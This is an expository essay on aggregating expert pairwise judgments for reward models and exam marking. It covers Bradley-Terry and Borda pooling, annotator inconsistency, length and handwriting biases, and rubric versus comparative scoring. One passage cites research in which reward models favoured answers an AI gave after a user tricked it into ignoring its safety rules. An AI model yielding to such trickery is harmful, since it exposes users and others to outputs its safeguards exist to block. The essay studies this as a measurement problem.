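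Negative weights add a further ambiguity, because changing the sign of every score and every judge's weight leaves each product β_k(a − b), and so every predicted choice, the same. We therefore can't tell from the data whether most judges are reliable and a few have the scale backwards, or the few are right and the rest have it backwards. A policy trained on scores with the wrong sign would learn to produce the worst answers it can.

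*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) handles this by starting all the scores at zero and all the judges with equal weight, so that the larger group sets the direction. In 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, the method found the right direction every time, but it was wrong every time with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. When the scores began at large random values, it found the right direction only 36 per cent of the time, even with three reliable experts out of four. All the experts were simulated, and real experts seldom have a scale exactly backwards. A few pairs with known answers would settle the direction, but if the experts disagree about quality itself, somebody must first decide whose answers to treat as known.

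### How pooling can reject the majority's favourite

Suppose that 60 per cent of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and no judge makes a mistake. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, and everyone prefers B to C. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the win rates are as follows.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
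|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

The pooled scale ranks B first, although most judges think A is the best answer and A wins both of its head-to-head comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit places B about 0.31 logits above A, which predicts that B will beat A 58 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 40 per cent. More judgments will not change this, because the fit already uses the exact proportions.

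*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general result that fitting Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average win rate, provided judges see all pairs equally often and the model can give each answer any score. This is the same ranking that the Borda count, a voting rule, produces. The proof relies on the fact that, in the fitted model, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the answer with the highest average win rate must also have the highest score.

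A, B and C can also be types of answer, such as cautious, detailed and chatty ones. Most prompts in a preference dataset have only two answers, but these types can appear in different pairs across thousands of prompts. If the reward model gives each type a score, the same arithmetic applies.

Whether B deserves to win depends on how strongly the judges feel, which their rankings do not show. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A, so B is a good compromise. If the majority instead values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.95 and A at 0.9, the rankings are the same, but the averages are 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B.

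Researchers call the worst-case loss of this kind distortion, and usually express it as the best available average value divided by the average value of the option chosen. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that one person's repeated choices would reveal how strong their preferences are, because people waver more when two options are close in value. Pooling choices from different people obscures this signal, because a 60 to 40 split could mean that everyone is wavering or that two groups are certain of opposite answers.

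*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers with deep but narrower support. A developer may want that from a general assistant. The usual criticism is that it rewards blandness, and an expert panel may be most useful for the distinctive answers its members disagree on.

The winner also depends on how often judges compare each pair and how the developer records the results. If judges compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A moves into first place. A also wins if the developer reduces each pair to a majority label before fitting, because it beats both alternatives. Halpern and colleagues identify this second method as another established voting rule, the Copeland rule. Changing the sampling plan or the label format can therefore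 change which group of judges prevails, even though the developer may consider it a technical adjustment.

Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose there are only two answers, and A beats B by 60 to 40. Then someone adds C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. B now ranks first because it has gained an opponent it always beats, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Halpern and colleagues note that language models naturally produce many versions of the same answer. Removing exact duplicates is easy, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

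The majority could also get its way by lying. If the 60 per cent claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges have an incentive to misreport whenever their choices shape the final model. Hired experts may care little which answer wins, but a specialist who thinks a rival school of practice is dangerous might care a lot. Several recent papers study pooling methods that remove this incentive. One of them, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), focuses on random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, but few exam boards would accept letting one randomly chosen examiner decide a result.

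Giving each judge a weight does not solve the problem either. A model with judge weights, fitted to the same choices by maximum likelihood, puts A first. It gives the 40 per cent who prefer B a weight of zero or, if negative weights are allowed, a negative weight, so that their votes for B over A count as evidence for A. These judges never made a mistake, yet they get the weight that would suit someone who was guessing or had the scale backwards. If the developer had hired the two groups in the opposite proportions, B would come first and the judges who prefer A would get the zero or negative weight.

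A reward model can also go wrong when all the judges agree. If each answer's score can be adjusted separately and judges compare all pairs equally often, an answer that everyone prefers to another will score higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a proof by Ge and colleagues that this is not guaranteed when scores must be weighted sums of fixed features. The weights that best fit the other pairs may then give the unanimously preferred answer the lower score. A large network that learns its own features is more flexible, but it must also fit many pairs with one set of weights.

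### Votes without a settled view

All of these results assume that each judge has a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues question this and divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is one formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread question. The fourth type is a genuine preference. They recommend discarding or down-weighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fixing the process behind artifacts. Only genuine preferences call for methods that represent a variety of views.

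Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses. In 44 cases, the same person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply to a simple "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions partly follow from the definitions, because the researchers separated the first two types by content. A changed score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude, while a changed score for a controversial question usually counted as a constructed preference.

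In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so their inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may partly be an effect of the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce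 a better reward model. Even so, removing them can change the standard for harm as well as reduce noise.

The figure of 18.6 per cent probably does not apply to experts judging craft. The annotators were not experts, the questions were often contested, and they gave ratings instead of choosing between two items. Someone who uses the rating scale differently from day to day might still consistently prefer one answer to another. Exam data also give direct evidence that experts' choices are more than non-attitudes. If examiners chose at random, the scales from two halves of a panel would not correlate, but the median correlation in the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed was 0.79.

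Agreement between halves cannot rule out constructed preferences, though, because judges who all respond to the same cue will also agree. Experts are most likely to construct a preference when the question goes beyond what they practise. A programmer has probably formed a view on which of two functions is easier to maintain, but may never have considered which of two apologies from a coding assistant sounds more sincere. Repeating a small sample of pairs a few weeks later, with the order swapped and the question reworded, would show which views are stable. It would not reveal a judge who consistently misreads the criterion, so developers should also ask some judges to explain their choices.

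### One standard or visible disagreement

The case for a single pooled standard is strongest when someone has to act on the result. A student needs one grade, which should not depend on which examiner read the essay, and training a policy requires one score for each answer. If the experts share a standard and differ only in how precisely they apply it, pooling gives the best estimate of that standard, and reporting every split would make ordinary errors look like deep disagreements. Even when standards differ, an average of many experts may be fairer than the view of the expert with the most authority.

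Gray, Lindsay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rendering transparency to ranking in educational assessment via Bayesian comparative judgement* that a single scale hides the disagreement people most need to see in a high-stakes assessment. Their method estimates how much assessors agree on each pair and sends the most contentious pairs to a chief assessor. It can also keep a separate scale for each learning outcome, such as critical thinking or technical skill, and combine the scales with weights set in advance. A student who disputes a grade can then see whether the assessors disagreed about the work or whether the course gave more weight to other outcomes.

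Keeping disagreement visible also has drawbacks. If a chief assessor decides every contested pair, one person's judgment becomes the standard for the work where the standard is in doubt. It would also take one person years to review the contested pairs in a dataset of 100,000. Separate scales require judges to make more choices, and someone still has to decide how much weight each scale gets.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having reward models predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic data that mixed labels from judges asked to choose the more helpful and honest answer with labels from judges asked to choose the answer that avoided helping with harmful requests. The predicted range was wide where the two criteria conflicted. When the researchers penalised answers with a wide range, the reward model was much less likely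 to favour answers the AI gave after a user had tricked it into ignoring its safety rules.

A wide range of judgments could come from two schools of expert opinion, a badly worded question, or judges who were guessing. A penalty on disagreement that makes sense for safety could also teach a medical assistant to avoid every subject on which doctors differ. To find out why judges disagreed, the developer needs to keep each vote with the judge's identity and instructions, because nobody can recover the separate votes from a pooled score.

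## Which features of the work sway judges' choices

Keeping a record of each judge's votes can help explain disagreement, but it cannot reveal a preference that all the judges share, such as one for neat handwriting.

### Why more judgments do not remove a shared bias

Suppose the pooled value v of a script is

v = q + bf + e

Here q is the script's true quality, f is how much of some irrelevant feature, such as neatness, it has compared with the average script, b is the average credit judges give for that feature, and e is error. If each script has n comparisons from many different judges, the variance of e is roughly k/n for some constant k, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The term bf does not depend on n, so with unlimited judging v approaches q + bf instead of q.

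For example, suppose true quality has a variance of 1.5, the credit for neatness has a variance of 0.5, k is 5, and neatness and quality are unrelated.

| Comparisons per script | Reliability | Correlation with true quality | Correlation with neatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

More comparisons by the panel bring the scale closer to true quality by removing random error, but the scale's correlation with true quality never rises above 0.87. They also make the scale follow neatness more closely.

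Exam researchers call a feature construct-irrelevant if it is not part of what the assessment should measure. This depends on the assessment's purpose: spelling is irrelevant in most physical education exams but central in a spelling test. Researchers test whether such features sway judges by comparing the scale with outside measures, asking judges for their reasons, or altering the work to see whether the choices change.

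### Comparing the scale with other results

A scale of mathematical understanding should correlate much more with other mathematics results than with writing results. Jones and Inglis (2023) report in *The validity of comparative judgement* that numeracy scores predicted the scale among secondary students, but writing scores did not. Among primary pupils, both scores predicted it, so the scale partly measured how well the younger children wrote.

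Agreement with ordinary marks is weaker evidence of a scale's accuracy than it looks, because the same features may sway both markers and judges. In the example above, marks from examiners who liked neatness as much as the judges did would correlate almost perfectly with a large panel's scale, but neither the marks nor the scale would correlate with true quality above 0.87.

Researchers can also count features of the work and see which ones predict a high place on the scale. Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, cites a study of mathematics answers in which the amount written and the use of numbers and graphics predicted an answer's place on the scale. Students who understand more may write more, so this does not prove that the judges rewarded length.

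In *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment* (McMahon and Jones, 2015), 154 students aged 14 and 15 at an Irish secondary school wrote up a chemistry experiment on how potassium chloride dissolves. Three of the four questions needed short factual answers, while question 3 was more open. Five teachers made 1,550 comparisons, each time choosing the script that showed more scientific understanding. Two of them also marked every script with a rubric.

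The scale and the marks correlated at 0.72. Three of the students whose scripts differed most on the two measures had moderate to high marks but ranked low on the scale. They had earned most of their marks on the short questions and done badly on question 3, where one had written nothing. A fourth student had moderate marks but ranked second on the scale, because the teachers thought her account of the method showed real understanding.

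McMahon and Jones calculated how strongly the mark on each question predicted a script's place on the scale, holding marks on the other questions constant. Question 3 had a weight of 0.60, and no other question had a weight above 0.19. They conclude that comparative judgement favoured understanding, while marking favoured recall.

The weights were different when 37 of the students compared the same scripts, at 0.28 for question 3 and 0.29 and 0.28 for the first two factual questions. The students' scale had a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.89, slightly higher than the teachers' 0.87. If both scales measured the same quality, these reliabilities imply a correlation of about 0.88, but the actual correlation was 0.74. Judged by reliability alone, the students' scale would be slightly preferable.

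It is less certain that the teachers were responding to the understanding shown in the answers. They averaged 33 seconds per comparison, and may have focused on question 3 partly because its answers contained the most writing.

### Asking judges for their reasons

In *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues (2018) asked 27 Flemish teachers to compare argumentative texts by 135 students in their fifth year of secondary school and to explain each choice briefly, straight after making it. Of the 596 explanations, 61 per cent mentioned how the text was organised and 59 per cent its argumentation. About 46 per cent mentioned both complex qualities like these and simpler matters such as spelling, referencing or layout. Only 1 per cent mentioned the simpler matters alone.

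*Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores* (Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2,599 comparisons by 64 assessors, apparently including the same 27 teachers. Assessors again commented most on argumentation and organisation, and they mentioned layout in 17 per cent of comparisons. The researchers sorted the assessors into four groups by what they tended to mention. Nine "broadly focused" assessors mentioned layout about half the time, compared with 9 to 15 per cent of the time in the other groups. Neither experience nor occupation predicted an assessor's group, so a developer could not use CVs to balance a panel.

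In the geography session that Whitehouse and Pollitt ran, judges also wrote notes on their decisions. Whitehouse (2012) found that the notes were mostly in the language of the exam's mark scheme. The judges may have shared the intended standard, or they may only have known which reasons they were expected to give.

Such explanations show what judges notice and are willing to mention. In the 2018 study, judges mentioned length in only 33 of 2,054 remarks. But a teacher who preferred an essay because it was longer might sincerely write that its arguments were better developed.

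### Changing one feature at a time

An experiment in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) avoids this problem. It tested four features using a GCSE physical education exam that gave no credit for spelling, punctuation or grammar. The researchers chose ten scripts with hard-to-read handwriting, ten with messy crossings-out and insertions, ten with poor spelling, punctuation or grammar, and ten with many wrong answers. Forty volunteers copied out the scripts to produce pairs that differed in a single feature. For the last group, the altered version left some wrong answers blank, which should not change the mark because wrong and blank answers both earn zero.

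The researchers mixed these scripts with 40 from the previous year and asked ten experienced examiners to rank them in packs of four. Each examiner ranked 20 packs, saw only one version of any altered script, and did not know about the alterations. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the standard errors that Chambers and Cunningham report.

| Change to the script | Average shift, in logits | 95% confidence interval | Rough equivalent in marks (out of 60) |
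|---|---|---|---|
| Easier handwriting | +0.93 | −0.02 to 1.88 | +4.7 |
| Neater appearance | +0.19 | −1.28 to 1.66 | +1.0 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | −0.45 to 0.95 | +1.3 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −1.04 | −1.92 to −0.16 | −5.2 |

A shift of 1.04 logits means that judges would prefer the script with wrong answers to the matching script with blanks about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier experiment by Bramley with chemistry scripts found an effect in the same direction, worth about two marks, but it was not statistically significant. The effect of handwriting was nearly as large as that of blanks, but it was not quite statistically significant.

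Chambers and Cunningham conclude that appearance and spelling did not seem to affect judges' choices. But they used only ten scripts per feature, too few to rule out an effect, at least for appearance. The interval for neater appearance includes effects larger than the one they found for handwriting.

The researchers also watched each examiner work for about half an hour while thinking aloud. Half of the examiners remarked on crossings-out, the feature with the smallest measured effect. Six mentioned handwriting, and in a later survey two said it might be a problem and they had tried to ignore it. Hard-to-read handwriting can affect a choice by leaving an examiner unsure whether an answer is right. It can also affect how an examiner feels about the work, as one admitted to feeling more positive about neat work.

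One examiner took blank answers as a sign of "a big gap in knowledge", and perhaps a wrong answer does sometimes show more knowledge than no answer. If so, the examiners were using real evidence that earns no marks under the mark scheme. Even after an experiment shows that a feature sways judges, somebody has to decide whether judges should take that feature into account.

Chambers and Cunningham recommend giving judges practice, feedback and discussion before they start. They are more cautious about warning judges of particular biases, because judges might overcompensate.

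### What sways AI markers and reward models

With AI answers, developers worry about surface features: length, a confident tone, formatting such as headings and bullet points, and position in the pair. AI judges can respond to these features directly, and reward models can learn to respond to them from human labels.

The clearest recent evidence on length comes from OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*. Researchers at Cambridge and other British universities had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays that already had official marks from human examiners. The AI models gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with complex sentences, a varied vocabulary and more words that connect ideas. These links were mostly small but statistically significant. Varied vocabulary was the strongest predictor, especially for Gemini and Claude. The same features had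 almost no relationship with the human marks.

The AI markers also agreed with one another much more than with the examiners. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, every pair of models scored above 0.74. The three models' combined marks agreed with the human marks at 0.61 in Cambridge, 0.42 in Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. Two human markers often agree only moderately on essays too, and the Cambridge figure was close to the level expected between them. Even so, treating the agreement between models as evidence of accuracy would have led to far too much confidence in their marks.

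Combining the models did not remove their shared error. All three gave middling marks too often, so they tended to mark an essay several points too low if an examiner had given it 75, and several points too high if the examiner had given it 50. Pairwise choices would avoid much of this problem, since compressing the marks does not change which essay ranks higher. They would still reflect a bias toward long essays, because that bias can change the ranking.

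OPRAISE compared existing essays without altering them, so its results do not prove that length itself raised the marks. Longer essays may have had merits that the examiners overlooked. The models marked one essay at a time and might respond differently when choosing between two.

For some tasks, developers can check choices against answers that a program has verified. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same language model and counted how often each reward model scored the correct one higher. The best did so 69 per cent of the time. A simple baseline that, judging by its name, favours verbose answers was right 46 per cent of the time overall and 31 per cent on programming problems. If that baseline does pick the longer answer, a reward model that learned to favour length would do worse than chance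 at recognising correct programs. The reward models are old now, but the test still works because style cannot change whether a program passes.

Position bias is easier to deal with than length bias. An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot favour an answer for coming first or second. The people or AI models that supply its labels see answers in pairs, but the developer can randomise the order. If the better answer is ahead by 1 logit and judges give the first answer a bonus of 1 logit, the better answer wins 88 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. The average is 69 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80 logits. Randomising therefore shrinks the measured gap but does not favour either answer. No similar method works for length or tone, because those features stay with the answer wherever it appears.

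A developer can copy Chambers and Cunningham's design much more cheaply for these features. Software can remove the bullet points from an answer, or delete "certainly" and "without doubt", and the reward model can score both versions immediately. If the shifts varied as much as those for handwriting, 1,000 altered answers would reduce the standard error from 0.42 to 0.04. These tests need care because lengthening an answer usually adds claims, and removing a warning changes the advice. In some fields, tone is also part of an answer's quality. A doctor should mark down an answer for sounding certain about a doubtful diagnosis, but not for stating an established fact plainly.

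### Do experts see qualities that no list names?

Advocates of comparative judgement might object to these tests on the grounds that experts recognise qualities such as creativity or conceptual understanding more easily than they can define them. An experienced judge who chooses freely can draw on everything they know, including what a rubric leaves out because its author could not put it into words. Pollitt went further and suggested that agreement among many judges about which work is better is the best evidence of validity one could want.

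Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and find it incomplete because its advocates attribute validity to the judges' expertise but rarely say who counts as an expert. Pollitt was even willing to invite parents, politicians and journalists to judge, and to leave out their choices if they turned out to misfit, which comes close to defining an expert as someone who agrees with the panel. Kelly and colleagues also see a conflict between valuing varied expert views and removing judges whose views differ. The Irish study gives them a further objection, since teachers and students valued different things but produced equally reliable scales.

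Critics also question the psychology behind the method. Advocates often cite the experimental psychologist Donald Laming's claim that all judgments are comparisons. They seldom mention that Laming thought such comparisons were little better than a rough ordering, and very open to suggestion when they had no objective basis. He advised limiting exams to questions that markers could mark objectively.

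Jones and Inglis agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak basis for changing exams, but say they never relied on it. They point to their group's many studies comparing scales with other evidence. In some of these, research mathematicians produced reliable scales of mathematical work, while people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 did not. Jones also cites a study in which secondary students assessed one another's work. Independent groups agreed well when they compared pieces (an average correlation of 0.86) but not at all when they judged them singly (−0.02). This answers the criticism that comparisons have no proven advantage, but only for reliability. The evidence on mathematicians is better because it shows that the choices depended on knowledge, though mathematicians could still share a bias. In one of Jones and Inglis's studies, expert judges said that untidy presentation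 had counted against a script.

In the Irish results, marks on the four questions explained 60 per cent of the variation in the teachers' scale, and an SSR of 0.87 implies that about 13 per cent was error. The teachers seem to have agreed on the remaining 27 per cent or so, which the marks do not explain. Some of it is probably error in the marking, and the SSR may be too high with only five judges. The rest could be understanding that the rubric missed or a shared liking for something irrelevant.

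To separate the two, researchers would need an outcome that the judges could not influence, such as how well the students design their next experiment. If the teachers' scale predicts that outcome better than the rubric marks do, even among scripts of similar length and neatness, the teachers saw something real that the rubric left out. If it predicts no better, and the choices shift when only the presentation changes, the sceptics have the stronger case. The same test would work for programmers who compare code, because a developer can later count the faults that other programmers introduce when they modify it.

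Many expert choices can't be checked against an outcome, at least not soon enough to be useful. For example, nobody can easily check which of two legal arguments was more elegant. Altering the answers can still expose particular biases in these choices, but only the ones that somebody has thought to test.

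## Pairwise judgment compared with scoring against criteria

Advocates of comparative judgement say that experts notice qualities missing from any list of criteria. They often also claim that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one, so an exam board learns more from a choice between two essays than from two separate marks. If this is right, a developer should ask experts to choose between answers even when they could score each one against a rubric. The claim is hard to test because the test requires samples whose true order is known independently of both methods.

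### Lawyers who did both

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, avoided this problem by creating the differences in quality themselves. They took 30 legal tasks, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief or drawing up a checklist for a share purchase, from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do every task at three levels, instructing it to produce work that was excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. They generated 50 versions for each task at each level, so two lawyers seldom read the same text.

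The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Each lawyer alternated between two methods, scoring all three levels against a rubric on one task and comparing them in pairs on the next. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with between 2 and 26 criteria. The final dataset has 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
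| Rank correlation between the pooled order and the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that put two levels in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the second row, the researchers checked which of two outputs had the higher rubric score and counted a tie as half right. The gap of 12.7 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6. Eight AI models that did the same work as the lawyers also recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by scoring them.

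The rubrics failed mainly because their criteria did not distinguish between levels of quality. On about three-quarters of the checks, two outputs of different quality got the same points for the same criterion. Between excellent and good outputs, the excellent one got more points 13 per cent of the time and fewer 11 per cent of the time. Scoring the outputs more times would not help much, because the average scores would only settle on the order the rubric implies.

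### How choices that are often wrong can give the right order

A lawyer's choice was right about two times in three, but the pooled choices gave the right order on 83 to 97 per cent of the tasks, depending on which two levels were compared. Each pair of levels had about 17 choices per task. If each choice has a two-thirds probability of being right and the lawyers' mistakes are independent, a majority of 17 will be right 92 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed results.

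By the same arithmetic, a majority of 17 rubric judgments, each right 54.2 per cent of the time, is right only about 64 per cent of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap between the two methods from 13 points to 29. Rank correlation widens it further, because with three levels the right order scores 1, an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5, and random orders average zero. The contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 therefore describes what a panel of 17 can achieve. For a developer who buys one label per pair, the relevant figures are 66.9 and 54.2 per cent.

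Pooling works this well only if the lawyers' mistakes are independent. Their choices matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2 per cent of the time, close to the 64 per cent or so that independent mistakes would produce, so the figure gives no evidence of shared errors. But it could not reveal a shared preference for something that correlated with quality, as length did in these texts.

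### How much of the advantage was length

The better output was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the pairs. The lawyers were clearly not just picking the longer text, or they would have been right almost every time. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge 300 pairs again after Claude had rewritten only the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent output in 70.3 per cent of these pairs, but now chose it in 43.7 per cent.

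The researchers split the original advantage with a simple model. Let L be the part of the advantage that goes with length and Q the part that goes with everything else, both in percentage points. Then

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66 per cent. The estimate is rough, since the 95 per cent interval for the share that remains runs from 6 to 57 per cent. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent output 57 per cent of the time, and a majority of 17 such choices would be right about 72 per cent of the time instead of 92.

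This model assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing but length. The second assumption is doubtful because a longer legal memo may cover exceptions that the short one missed, in which case some of the lawyers who changed their minds were right to do so. The researchers also didn't repeat the rubric scoring on the longer texts, so we can't tell whether added length would have swayed the rubric scores less than the pairwise judgments.

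The results also call for caution because the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while a real memo may be thorough but unclear. The study also used one rubric per task, and a better rubric might have separated the levels. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice picked the intended output 74 per cent of the time, while those with twenty years or more did so only 56 per cent of the time. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length or disagreed with how the prompts defined quality.

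### Exam essays, where scoring was cheaper

The lawyers had three texts to put in order, so three comparisons covered every pair. An exam board needs to place thousands of essays on one scale, so each essay must be compared with many others. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, measured how much work this takes, using essays from a GCSE English Language exam and 15 of the examiners who normally mark it.

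Walland and Benton tried three methods on separate sets of 150 essays. Examiners compared one set in random pairs and sorted another into order in packs of ten. For the third set, ten examiners used a simplified mark scheme, called levels-only. They gave each essay a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and a level from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without deciding where within the level it belonged. Walland and Benton then discarded judgments at random to see how each method would perform with fewer. As an outside check, they correlated the results with the students' marks for a similar essay in another paper of the same GCSE.

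| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | 0.50 to 0.73 (earlier studies) | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
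| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

A comparison took 3.65 minutes and a levels-only score took 3.13 minutes. Each comparison counts towards two essays, so ten comparisons per essay take about 18 minutes an essay, or 304 hours per thousand essays. Scoring by three levels-only markers took roughly half as long and predicted the other essay equally well. A comparison has two possible outcomes and a levels-only score has eleven, so it takes several comparisons to learn as much about an essay as from one score.

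Walland and Benton calculated reliability differently for pairs and levels-only, so a 0.84 on one measure is not necessarily better than a 0.75 on the other. For pairs, they used something close to scale separation reliability (SSR), which depends on how far the fitted model spreads out the best and worst essays. For levels-only, they used the share of variation in marks that came from the essays rather than the examiners. The correlations with the other essay are safer to compare, but they come from different essays, and the differences between the three new methods were not statistically significant. The times also exclude training and writing the mark scheme, and including these should favour pairs.

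Still, the figures lend little support to the idea that comparing is the better use of an examiner's hour. The packs also show how reliability can mislead. With seven or eight packs per essay, their reliability rose to 0.92, the highest in the study, but their correlation with the other essay was only 0.64. (Part of the reason may be the essays, because ordinary marks for this set also predicted a little less well.)

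The lawyers and the examiners scored in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A lawyer with a rubric might check 20 separate points and add them up. An examiner using levels-only made two broad judgments, after at least three years of marking this exam and with a clear picture of each level. Both results fit the view that broad judgments work better than long checklists for this kind of task. A developer whose experts have never shared a scale might find levels-only scores less consistent than Walland and Benton did.

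### Better comparisons or simply more judges?

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, explained the success of comparative judgement without relying on comparison itself. In their view, the method works because several people judge each script, the task is simple enough to do quickly, and a statistical model removes differences in severity between judges. Ordinary marking could have all three features. Walland and Benton later added that the benefit may also come from reading each essay holistically, which can be done without comparing it to another.

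Benton and Gallacher tested this on the 150 GCSE essays that Vitello and Bramley had used to study adaptive pairing. Seventeen markers had marked every essay, and a separate group of examiners had compared the essays in random pairs. For each comparison, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of the markers had given the two essays and recorded the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were tied. This gave them a second set of choices with the same pairs and the same number of judges, but based on marks instead of direct comparison.

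| Source of the scores | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework in English Language | Correlation with English Literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted for severity and spread | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two markers, adjusted | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real choices, about 13 per essay | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Choices rebuilt from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
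| Average of all 17 markers | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The rebuilt choices did as well as the real ones, though nobody would use them in practice because they need many sets of marks. The real choices predicted the students' other results better than one marker did, but no better than two markers whose marks had been adjusted, and they took longer. With about 125 students, each correlation has a standard error of around 0.06, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either kind of choice. The marking time is only an estimate from a questionnaire.

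*Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* challenges one part of this explanation. It reanalyses published studies using raw scores instead of modelled ones, and finds that leaving out the statistical model lowered reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases. If the model seldom matters, more of the method's success must come from the number of judgments.

Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, tested the claim about comparing more directly by looking at single decisions. For every pair of exam scripts that examiners had compared, Gill recorded which script the examiner chose and which had received the higher mark in the real exam. He then checked how well each verdict agreed with the two students' marks on their other papers. The marks agreed better with the other papers in 16 of 20 datasets. For one English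 Language paper, the correlation was 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for choices. The 20 datasets come from only ten judging exercises, because Gill analysed comparisons within one exam session separately from comparisons between sessions. The marks did better in eight of the ten.

Gill suggests that examiners either reward different skills when they compare or decide less well. Comparing can be worthwhile even if each decision is worse, because it is faster. At the speeds Walland and Benton recorded, marking two essays in the ordinary way takes about 18 minutes and comparing them takes less than four, so an examiner could make nearly five comparisons in the time it takes to mark two essays.

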